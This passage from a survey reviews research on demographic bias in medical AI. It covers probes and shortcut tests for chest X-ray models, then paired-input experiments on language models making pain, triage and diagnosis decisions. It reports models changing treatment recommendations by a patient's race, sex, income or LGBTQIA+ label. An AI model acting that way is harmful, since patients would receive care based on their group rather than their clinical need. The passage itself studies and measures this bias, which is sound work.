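Drenkow and colleagues audited doctors' notes for stigmatising language and found that medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex for two of three tasks. About 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetrics patients were female, so a model that relied on specialty alone could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

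### What a probe measures

The usual test of whether a disease model encodes a sensitive attribute is a probe, a new output layer trained to predict the attribute from the frozen model. A probe's score means little on its own, so Brown and colleagues compared theirs with two reference points. On a set of NIH X-rays, guessing the average age for every patient was off by an average of 13.6 years, and a network trained from the start to predict age was off by 6.4 years. Probes on three disease models were off by 11.3 to 11.9 years, so those models had kept some information about age but discarded most of it.

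Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of images, and add a small diagnostic layer of their own. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, published probe results for three such models on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford:

| Foundation model | Age | Race | Sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
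| BiomedCLIP (biomedical images and text) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 (general images) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO (radiology images) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The figures are AUROCs. RAD-DINO's may be somewhat high because its training data included CheXpert. DINOv2's result is more useful for interpreting probes because its developers trained it on general images and not for diagnosis, yet its features reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly. Detailed image features contain such information whether or not a task requires it. The probe would still score 0.98 even if a diagnostic layer on top of DINOv2 ignored sex entirely.

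Askari and Golnari tested whether an attacker could work out that a particular patient's images were in the training data, and found that this was no easier for patients whose age, race or sex the features encoded more strongly. This privacy result has no bearing on whether the models use these attributes in diagnosis. Their experiments with erasing age from the features suggest that encoded age does matter for diagnosis.

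Probes are only one kind of detector, and different kinds often disagree. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 detection methods to features from several image models. Six or seven of the methods flagged race as a shortcut on CheXpert, but three of the 13 also flagged every artificial dataset that contained no shortcut. Without those three, the count was three or four out of ten on CheXpert and only two out of ten on MIMIC-CXR. A frequency-based method that also flagged shortcuts often gave a false alarm every time on artificial data with 512 features, and at least one of the real models has 768 features. The evidence about race in MIMIC-CXR may therefore rest on one or two methods.

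Cajas and colleagues detected sex but not race with their probes, and suggest that the models encode race in a weaker, more scattered or non-linear form that a linear probe misses. Askari and Golnari's results are evidence against the non-linear explanation. In RAD-DINO, a linear probe for race scored 0.802 and a more flexible one 0.804, and in BiomedCLIP the flexible probe did slightly worse than the linear one. Cajas and colleagues had only about 1,500 to 2,000 images per collection and counted a probe as positive only above a fixed threshold, so a moderate signal could easily have fallen below it.

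### Encoding and unfairness in 3,456 models

If models use the attributes they encode, those that encode an attribute more strongly should tend to be less fair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested this by training 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR. Each model had one of four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), a collapsed lung, or the absence of any finding. The models covered every combination of these tasks with four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex together), six training methods, 12 choices of training parameters and three random starts.

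For every attribute, the models missed illness more often in some groups than in others. The largest gaps, up to 30 percentage points, were between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps for it. The correlation between encoding strength and gap size, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and enlarged hearts, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs.

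These correlations do not show that encoding causes the gaps. The models were built differently, and a parameter that makes a network fit its training data more closely could strengthen the encoding and separately widen the gap. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may not use what it encodes, although they write in their abstract that the models do rely on demographic shortcuts.

Their attempts to remove the gaps are better evidence because they deliberately changed the training. Group-robust training gives priority to whichever group the model currently serves worst. Adversarial training uses a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's features, and trains the model to make those predictions fail. An ordinary model for detecting enlarged hearts had a gap of 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults. Both methods could close this gap while keeping AUROC about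 the same.

The fairer a model's error rates were, the more its calibration differed between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age on the "no finding" task. This is partly unavoidable, because when groups differ in how often they are ill, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise their error rates and also be well calibrated for each group. On some tasks, the fairer models were also less precise, meaning that a smaller share of the patients they flagged had the condition.

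Fairness also did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Models that were accurate in Boston were usually accurate elsewhere, but whether fairness carried over depended on the task and the attribute. For effusion and age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and the combination of race and sex, it was −0.50, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have tended to select an unfair one elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but weak in three more.

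A model that is fair where it was trained can be unfair elsewhere, which may happen when the mix of patients or each group's risk differs. One model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays missed illness at almost the same rate in men and women there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. Across 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original hospital's data. Among the training methods, adversarial training transferred best. These results suggest that some of the encoded information affects decisions, but they do not show how much it does so in any particular model.

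### Turning the encoding up and down

Brown and colleagues designed a test for the question that probes leave open. They change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether its fairness changes too. For age and effusion, the test works as follows:

1. Train a network with two output layers that share the same features, one to detect effusion and the other to predict age.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age layer by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared features. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age, and a negative one weakens it.
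3. Repeat this with 25 factors and five random starts, which gives 125 networks. Discard any that detect effusion with an AUROC below 0.8.
4. Freeze each remaining network, measure its encoding of age with a probe, and measure how much its error rates change with the patient's age.
5. Check whether the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

If the networks use age as a shortcut, fairness should worsen as they encode age more strongly, but it should not change systematically if the encoding is incidental.

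The researchers also varied the training data to check that the test works. In the original NIH images, patients with effusion were on average three years older than those without it. For a biased version, the researchers dropped mainly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the difference to 11.2 years. For a balanced version, they matched the ages of the two groups. They also applied the test to race in models that detect enlarged hearts, and to age in the skin model whose acne predictions were unfair.

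| Condition and attribute | Training data | Correlation of encoding with unfairness | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effusion, age | Original | 0.22 (p = 0.02) | Detected |
| Effusion, age | Biased | 0.67 (p < 0.001) | Detected |
| Effusion, age | Balanced | −0.12 (p = 0.22) | Not detected |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 (p < 0.001) | Detected |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.18 (p = 0.07) | Not detected |

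In the table, a positive number always means that stronger encoding went with worse fairness. Brown and colleagues report the age correlations with the opposite sign because they measure encoding by the probe's error.

An age difference of three years produced a detectable shortcut for effusion, but a difference of 18.6 years did not produce one for acne. The strength of an attribute's correlation with a disease is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses it as a shortcut, at least when comparing different diseases. Within the effusion data, however, a stronger correlation led to a stronger shortcut.

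The clearest evidence against relying on probes alone comes from networks with similar probe results but very different variation in performance with age. Brown and colleagues compared effusion networks whose probes predicted patients' ages with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the networks trained on the balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the biased data.

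The test also produces alternative models. On the biased data, weakening the encoding of age roughly halved the unfairness and lowered the AUROC only slightly. For detecting enlarged hearts, some of the models were fairer by race than the original and just as accurate. Balancing the ages in the effusion data worked even better, almost eliminating the unfairness without reducing accuracy.

The test can detect a shortcut but does not measure how much the original model relies on it. It also requires a record of each patient's age or race, and enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably. Suppressing age may also damage features that the network needs for diagnosis. On the original effusion data, the networks that encoded age less were slightly fairer but also less accurate, so some of the change in fairness could have come from the lost accuracy.

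### Evidence against racial shortcuts

Glocker and colleagues looked for racial shortcuts in chest X-ray models and found little sign of them. They resampled test images from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR to compare groups more fairly. Sutariya and Petersen report that racial gaps in underdiagnosis tended to disappear once the comparison accounted for age, sex and which diseases the patients had. A model trained to detect a single disease encoded race only about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that such models learn racial shortcuts "only to a minor degree, if at all".

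The comparison with a network trained on everyday photographs supports this conclusion but does not prove it. If training for disease had made the network learn to detect race, it should have encoded race more strongly than the photograph network did. But the output layer could still use a small amount of race information that was present before that training.

This result may be compatible with the racial shortcut that Brown and colleagues detected for enlarged hearts, also on CheXpert, even though the two seem to conflict. The tests measure different things. Glocker and colleagues examined models after ordinary training, while Brown and colleagues pushed the encoding of race well above and below its usual level and found that fairness changed with it. A model could rely on race slightly after ordinary training and more heavily when someone strengthens the encoding.

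Adjusting for age and disease also changes how to interpret a gap between racial groups. If Black patients at a hospital are younger on average and the model misses more illness in young patients, it will miss more illness in Black patients. The adjustment shows that race is not the direct cause and suggests that developers should work on the age-related errors, but the model still misses more illness in Black patients. Resampling also can't fix labels that are less accurate for one group, because researchers still count errors against those labels.

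The reassuring result for single-disease models may not extend to foundation models. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared a foundation model with an ordinary disease network on 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. Sutariya and Petersen report that the foundation model's features differed more between racial groups than the ordinary network's did.

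### Changing the images

The simplest remedies alter the images before they reach the model. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, randomly rotated, stretched, shrank and warped chest X-rays during training. A network trained on these images to predict race identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.83, down from 0.95, and Asian patients with an AUROC of 0.71, down from 0.94. The AUROC for medical findings fell much less, from 0.744 to 0.724.

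The disease models also became slightly fairer. The difference in error rate shrank from 0.055 to 0.052 between racial groups, from 0.208 to 0.179 between age groups, and from 0.027 to 0.021 between the sexes, but all three changes were small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Hiding the patient's group probably did not cause them. The gap between the sexes shrank by the largest proportion, 22%, even though a network could still recognise sex almost perfectly from the distorted images (AUROC 0.986, compared with 0.992 before).

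Sutariya and Petersen tried three gentler changes. They blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them (masking), cut the image down to a rectangle containing the lungs (cropping), or evened out the contrast. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert:

| Change to the images | Race encoding (AUROC) | Diagnosis (AUROC) | Racial difference in diagnostic AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
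| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Masking weakened the encoding of race the most, but it made diagnosis worse and left the racial difference as large as before. Cropping reduced both the encoding and the difference with almost no loss of accuracy. The authors recommend cropping as a way to reduce racial shortcuts, but their results do not establish that it helped by reducing shortcuts. Adjusting the contrast reduced the difference nearly as much without weakening the encoding. On new images from MIMIC-CXR, none of the changes had much effect on the encoding, and cropping slightly widened the racial difference, from 0.033 to 0.035.

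A probe of Sutariya and Petersen's unmodified model scored only about 0.64 for race even on MIMIC-CXR, far below the scores Gichoya and colleagues obtained. Gichoya's team trained whole networks to detect race, which shows how much an image can reveal, while a probe shows only how much of that information a disease model has kept. Sutariya and Petersen had also already followed several recommendations from earlier research, such as using only frontal images.

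### Changing the training

Other remedies separate the disease from the attribute during training. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several of them on a deliberately extreme case. They selected CheXpert images so that a patient's sex correctly predicted whether they had effusion 95% of the time. They then tested the models on images where sex and effusion were unrelated and on images where the link was reversed.

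One remedy, rebalancing, repeats images with rare combinations of sex and effusion until all combinations are equally common. Other methods split the features into two parts, one for effusion and one for sex, and penalise the network for any statistical dependence between them, using measures such as distance correlation and mutual information. The researchers also tried adversarial training.

| Training method | Diagnosis, no link (AUROC) | Diagnosis, link reversed (AUROC) | Sex predicted from the effusion features |
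| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

In the last column, 50% is chance level. The model trained in the ordinary way scored slightly below that when the link was reversed, because it relied largely on sex. The best remedies removed nearly all of this reliance and also improved diagnosis when there was no link. Fairness and accuracy did not conflict in this experiment because the shortcut had hurt both.

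Rebalancing and adversarial training left about the same amount of information about sex in the models (67% and 69%), but on the reversed images the rebalanced model scored 0.84 and the adversarial one 0.64. The rebalanced model did almost as well as models that contained almost no information about sex. Diagnostic performance depended most on whether the training data made sex useful for predicting the diagnosis, which agrees with Brown and colleagues' results on balanced and biased data.

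Rebalancing works only on attributes that the developer has recorded and chosen to balance. A correlation of 95% is far stronger than most real ones, so the results show which methods can stop a model from relying on a strong shortcut, but not how much those methods would improve a typical hospital model.

### Erasing the attribute from the features

Developers who build on a foundation model may be unable to retrain it, but they can edit its features before adding a diagnostic layer. Askari and Golnari used LEACE, which edits the features so that a linear formula can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them. They erased age, race and sex together, trained new diagnostic layers on the edited features, and compared the errors.

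Before erasure, BiomedCLIP's underdiagnosis rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasure cut the gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. AUROC dropped by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. The gap shrank when the researchers changed the features, which is more direct evidence than a correlation that the original diagnostic layers used information tied to age.

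The results for race are much weaker. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty range included no change. With RAD-DINO, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points, even though the linear probe's score for race had dropped from 0.80 to 0.54. Most of that remaining gap probably comes from other causes, such as differences in age or label quality, or from information about race that the procedure did not remove.

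These results can be consistent with those of Kim and colleagues, who removed linear information about race or sex from similar models and saw almost no change in AUROC. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure underdiagnosis, which occurs when a sick patient's score falls below a fixed threshold. Slightly lowering the scores of all young patients changes the overall ranking little but can cause many more of them to be labelled as healthy. A study that reports only AUROC could therefore miss a shortcut that harms one group.

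Erasure can also overcorrect. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients over 80 went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it. Erasure was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's features afterward with an AUROC of 0.994. A nonlinear diagnostic layer could therefore still use that information.

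## Experiments that change a patient's description in a clinical text

A single word can change a patient's race in a written case, so clinical texts are well suited to paired-input tests. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, trace the method to labour economics. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names, although the résumés were otherwise identical.

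### One pair in full

Young and Matthews tested models on cases of acute pain. One pair describes a patient with the typical symptoms of a kidney stone:

| Part of the text | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | 38-year-old Black woman | 38-year-old White man |
| Symptoms | Sudden pain in the left flank for three hours, spreading to the groin; vomited twice | Same |
| Behaviour | Paces, grimaces, cannot sit still | Same |
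| Vital signs | Heart rate 104, blood pressure 142/88 | Same |
| Other facts | Blood in the urine, no known drug allergies, no history of substance use | Same |

Acting as an emergency physician, the model rates the patient's true pain from 0 to 10 and chooses between no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid and a strong opioid. In another version, the patient line in the prompt gives only a name and an age, such as "Tamika Jefferson, age 38" or "Todd Walsh, age 38".

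Suppose a model consistently chooses a strong opioid for the man and a weak one for the woman. The changed words must have caused the difference, because nothing else in the prompt changed. A probe of a model's internal values can't establish that. But this pair changes both race and sex, so it takes further pairs to find out which of them mattered. The test also doesn't reveal why the model reacted to the words, or which of the two answers is better for a patient with a kidney stone. With names there is a further doubt, since "Tamika" and "Todd" may suggest different ages and social classes as well as different races. (The objection that race cannot be switched like this at all applies to every version of the test.)

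### Answers that change on their own

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same prompt can differ. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens with clinical systems. For one system, 8.7% of pairs of repeated answers disagreed, as Young and Matthews report. The figure ranged from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for caution with controlled substances, the category closest to opioid prescribing.

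Many studies report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes when the patient's description does. A flip rate means little without a floor, the rate at which answers differ between runs of the same prompt. Even a comparison with the floor can make a difference in treatment look smaller than it is. If a model recommends a strong opioid with probability p for one patient and q for the other, two runs of the first prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which exceeds the average of the other two probabilities by (p − q)².

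Suppose one patient gets the drug in 60% of runs and the other in 50%. Repeated runs of the same prompt then disagree 49% of the time on average, and runs of the two patients' prompts disagree 50% of the time. The 10-point difference in treatment raises the flip rate by only one point. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate within the same-prompt floor is not evidence of fairness. They recommend testing the direction of the difference, meaning how much more often one patient gets the drug than the other.

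Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that models also react to trivial changes in wording, so this effect has to be subtracted along with random variation. On 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the researchers switched the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. They also reanalysed 100 clinical cases that earlier researchers had used to argue that models react to a patient's gender and style of writing, comparing each change with a paraphrase that altered about as much of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and all five concerned colourful language.

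This comparison tests whether a model reacts more to a change of gender than to rewording in general, so it could find no difference even if gender affects the model's answers. Paraphrases may push answers in all directions, while a change of gender may push them mostly one way. In a non-medical example from the same paper, a model had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the biography to a woman's flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but it lowered the model's odds of choosing "professor" by about 40%. The reanalysis could also have missed small effects because it used only 100 clinical cases.

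### Emergency patients with 32 descriptions

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a much larger experiment in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's sociodemographic description but kept the clinical details the same, and collected over 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. These patterns appeared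 in all nine models and held after correction for multiple comparisons. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) adds that the models changed their decisions only some of the time.

Some of these differences could have a clinical reason. A homeless patient may have nowhere to rest and no easy way to return if symptoms get worse, so a doctor might reasonably keep them in hospital longer, but this would not justify more invasive procedures. A doctor might also ask about mood when a patient belongs to a group with higher rates of depression, but a label alone is a weak reason to refer these patients for mental health assessments six times as often. The imaging result is the hardest to defend, because income can determine whether a patient can pay for a scan but not whether they need one. According to the summary, neither clinical reasoning nor established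 guidelines supported the differences.

More care is also not always better. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and an unneeded psychiatric referral can distract from a physical illness. The results therefore don't clearly divide patients into groups that benefit from the models' recommendations and groups that are disadvantaged by them.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, asked about diagnosis and treatment separately. This helps because a lack of insurance might explain a cheaper treatment but gives no reason to reorder the likely causes of a cough. The study used 19 cases with complaints such as chest pain, cough and headache, which had little or no connection to the patient's social characteristics. Each case had 32 versions with different combinations of sex, Han or minority ethnicity, education, income and health insurance.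 The researchers ran every prompt 25 times, producing 45,600 responses, and asked for likely diagnoses, diagnoses too dangerous to miss, next tests and next treatments.

The problem that the Mount Sinai team had found persisted in a newer model, GPT-5. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran it on 500 emergency cases with 32 patient labels and an unlabelled control. Its decisions varied with the labels as much as GPT-4o's did, and it seemed to be worse on several measures.

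### Triage by race and sex

Triage nurses assign emergency patients a level from 1 (needs immediate care) to 5 (not urgent). The standard US guidelines contain no explicit rules based on race or sex, so a model that follows them should give a patient the same level regardless of the race or sex stated. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real hospital records. It described each patient in 12 ways, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, which produced 2,280 scenarios for each of seven models.

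Race had a significant effect in five models and sex in three. The largest gap was in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and White men 3.05 for the same symptoms. Race also had a significant effect in Llama 3.1 70B, but the averages for all 12 descriptions were within 0.06 of one another. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effects.

Lee and colleagues write that White men were the least preferred group in all the models. Their figures show this for only three of the seven, and in one of those three White men tied with Asian men. In the other four, Black men, Native Hawaiian men or American Indian patients had the lowest priority. Even so, most of the large differences are the opposite of those seen with human clinicians, who tend to give patients from racial minorities less treatment. The researchers suggest that safety training may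 have overcorrected the models, though they did not test this.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the differences. In GPT-4o mini, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men fell from 0.66 to 0.23, and the effect of sex disappeared. The effect of race remained significant in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

### When the symptoms leave room for doubt

A patient's description can affect a model's diagnosis more when the symptoms are ambiguous. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short cases, half clearly describing anorexia and half ambiguous. They varied the patient's gender, race, age, income, command of English and place of residence, and asked ten model versions from five families for a single diagnosis.

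The models diagnosed anorexia in almost all of the clear cases, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of cases with White patients, 62% with Black patients and 71% with Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of cases with Asian patients, 25.4% with White patients and 7.4% with Latine patients. A model that passes a test on clear cases could therefore still treat groups very differently in ambiguous ones.

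The headline claim that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" to receive a depression diagnosis is misleading, because six is the ratio of the odds. The diagnosis was 2.5 times as common in Black patients as in White patients (62% compared with 24.8%). The average also obscures a reversal among men, where Black patients had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White patients had. The models never diagnosed depression in White women in 720 attempts across all ten versions, so all the White patients they diagnosed with depression were men.

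It would be surprising for ten different models to agree so completely about White women, and an accidental difference between the texts for different groups could produce such a pattern. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical wording within each pair was identical, and they have published the cases, so other researchers can check. The cases also describe a single disorder in three styles of writing, so the thousands of answers contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Until someone repeats the experiment with independently written cases, the exact figures deserve little weight.

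The models diagnosed anorexia in 17.5% of women and 29.8% of men. This difference would be hard to justify clinically. Anorexia is more common in women, so a doctor with an ambiguous case might lean slightly towards it for a female patient.

Uncertainty may also explain much of what Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions, first without a demographic description and then with each of six, and 20.3% of the answers changed. They treat accuracy and stability as separate abilities. In their results, though, the two mostly go together:

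| Model | Correct answers | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 59.3% |

The study is better evidence that these models are unstable than that they are biased. A model that doesn't know the answer will tend to change it after any edit to the prompt, or even when the prompt stays the same. The researchers used a setting with considerable randomness and did not subtract the rate at which answers change when the prompt is identical. Their descriptions also sometimes contradicted the case, as when "a 45-year-old white male" preceded a question about a 25-year-old woman. The model rates in the table average 36%, which does not match the overall rate of 20.3%, so the ranking of the models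 is more informative than the rates.

### Studies that found little or nothing

The most careful test of recent models found almost no effect. Young and Matthews ran their pain cases, and 50 others written by clinicians, through 24 configurations of 17 models. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model released a month earlier. They stated race and sex in half the tests and used only names and pronouns in the other half, expecting that names might reveal a bias that would not appear with explicit labels.

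None of the 1,386 comparisons between a patient and the White male reference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In 237 of the 238 comparisons on the clinicians' cases, the data ruled out a difference in pain rating of more than a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

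The findings on opioid decisions are less certain. In the first part of the study, which tested four models, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They cite a study of human emergency care in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A model could have reproduced that 11-point gap, and the first part might not have detected it. The larger second part also put looser limits on the possible differences in opioid decisions than on those in pain ratings.

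The result fits an earlier experiment by an unrelated team, which Young and Matthews describe. GPT-4 and Gemini assessed 40 real pain cases in every combination of race and sex, and neither attribute influenced the pain ratings or the opioid recommendations. But a 2021 study, Q-Pain, had found significant differences in how the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain. *Compared to What?* repeated the Q-Pain experiment with added baselines and found five significant demographic effects, but for four of them a harmless change to the text also had a significant effect.

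These results fit poorly with *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review that calls such biases pervasive. This may be partly because few of the earlier studies measured how often a model changes its answer at random. The tasks also differ. A pain rating for a patient with a broken thigh bone leaves less room for stereotyping than a psychiatric diagnosis based on vague symptoms. The Mount Sinai team tested labels that the pain studies did not include, such as homelessness and sexual orientation.

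These tests do not establish how the most capable models of late 2026 respond to such changes. The proprietary models that Young and Matthews chose are the developers' smaller, cheaper ones.

### Four ways to signal the same group

Most of these experiments use one kind of cue and treat the result as the model's response to a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. Users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had broken the law. In each case, the right answer did not depend on the user's race or sex. The researchers signalled that a user was Black or White in four ways:

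- a first name, in a note about the user
- an explicit label, in a similar note
- an earlier conversation between an AI model and a member of the group
- a translation of the question into African American English (for Black users only)

For each question, they then measured how much each cue shifted the answer compared with no cue, and correlated the different cues' shifts across questions. If a model responded to race itself, two cues for the same race should shift the answers in the same way.

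| What they compared | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Different lists of names, same race | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, same race | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The form of the cue mattered more than the race it signalled. Adding any name to the prompt changed the answers, in almost the same way for Black names as for White ones. Tonneau and colleagues also compared average answers, because a correlation cannot detect a uniform gap. If a model told every Black user to ask for $1,000 less, the correlation between answers to Black and White users would still be perfect. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit labels often produced one. With GPT-5.2, some cues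 made a favourable answer to a legal question more likely for Black users and others made it less likely.

An auditor who tests a model using only names could conclude that it is fair, while another who uses only dialect could conclude that the same model is unfair, even if neither makes a mistake. This is partly because some cues signal the group more strongly than others. When asked to guess users' race, Llama 3.1 8B mostly answered "White" unless the prompt stated the race. A model that doesn't connect a name with a race can pass a test that uses only names and still react to race when a medical record mentions it.

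The other reason is that every cue introduces something besides the attribute it is meant to signal. For example, a model may react to the grammar and spelling of African American English, regardless of who wrote the sentence. The effect can still harm people who write that way, because they will get different answers.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) describes a way to separate some of these influences in triage cases. The researchers change the patient's gender but keep the name, or replace the name with another that signals the same gender and race, such as "Aaliyah" for "Keisha". If replacing the name alters the triage level as often as changing the gender does, the model may be reacting to individual names.

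### What the user talked about before

Users rarely tell a chatbot their race, but they do talk about their lives. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took more than 34,000 real conversations whose participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They added a question about health, law, politics, benefits or salary to the end of each conversation and compared three models' answers.

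Differences between groups were often statistically significant but small. Where they were significant, the salaries a model recommended to the two most distinct groups differed by $342 on average and $883 at most. In the other subjects, at most about two answers in 50 differed, and medical and legal questions had the fewest differences. Recommended salaries varied much more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

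The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than the user's demographic group did. A user who had discussed a job search received different salary advice from one who had discussed travel. The models were also poor at identifying users' characteristics. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, was more accurate than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven characteristics, gender and command of English.

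Topic can still act as a proxy for group membership, since some groups talk about certain subjects more than others. In most of the conversations, participants started from a prompt or theme set by the organisers, so the groups had less opportunity to differ in topic. The small group differences may therefore understate what happens in ordinary use. A paired-input test that changes only a name would miss the effect of topic because it keeps the topic the same.

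### From written cases to real patients

Paired-input tests of clinical models also change only the patient's stated group, but doctors may describe patients from different groups differently. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which a single sentence of stigmatising language made models recommend less aggressive emergency care. If doctors write such sentences more often about Black patients, a model could recommend worse care for them and still pass every test that changes only the word "Black".

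Other features of the tests could exaggerate the harm. McCalla and colleagues required one diagnosis with no explanation, so a slight preference for depression over anorexia changes the answer completely. A doctor who asked for a list of possible diagnoses might have seen both with either description of the patient. Doctors can also examine the patient and reject the model's advice. But automated intake systems and triage chatbots often have to choose one category, so the test format resembles some real uses.

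A changed answer is evidence of harm only if researchers know which answer was right. Young and Matthews describe one triage audit that compared models' priorities with what later happened to the patients. In that audit, mentioning psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use caused harmful changes in priority, while mentioning race, language or insurance status did not.

For an individual patient, the hospital's choice of model may matter more than how the model responds to the patient's race. In Young and Matthews' tests, the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses under one configuration and 93% under another. The configurations also differed in serving software and prompt format, so the choice of model may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a hospital that tested one configuration and installed another would learn little about how its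 patients would be treated.

None of these experiments followed patients whose treatment a model had influenced. The team behind the *Nature Medicine* study plans to simulate longer clinical conversations and then to pilot models in hospitals to measure their effects, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

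## Experiments with language models on loan applications and court cases

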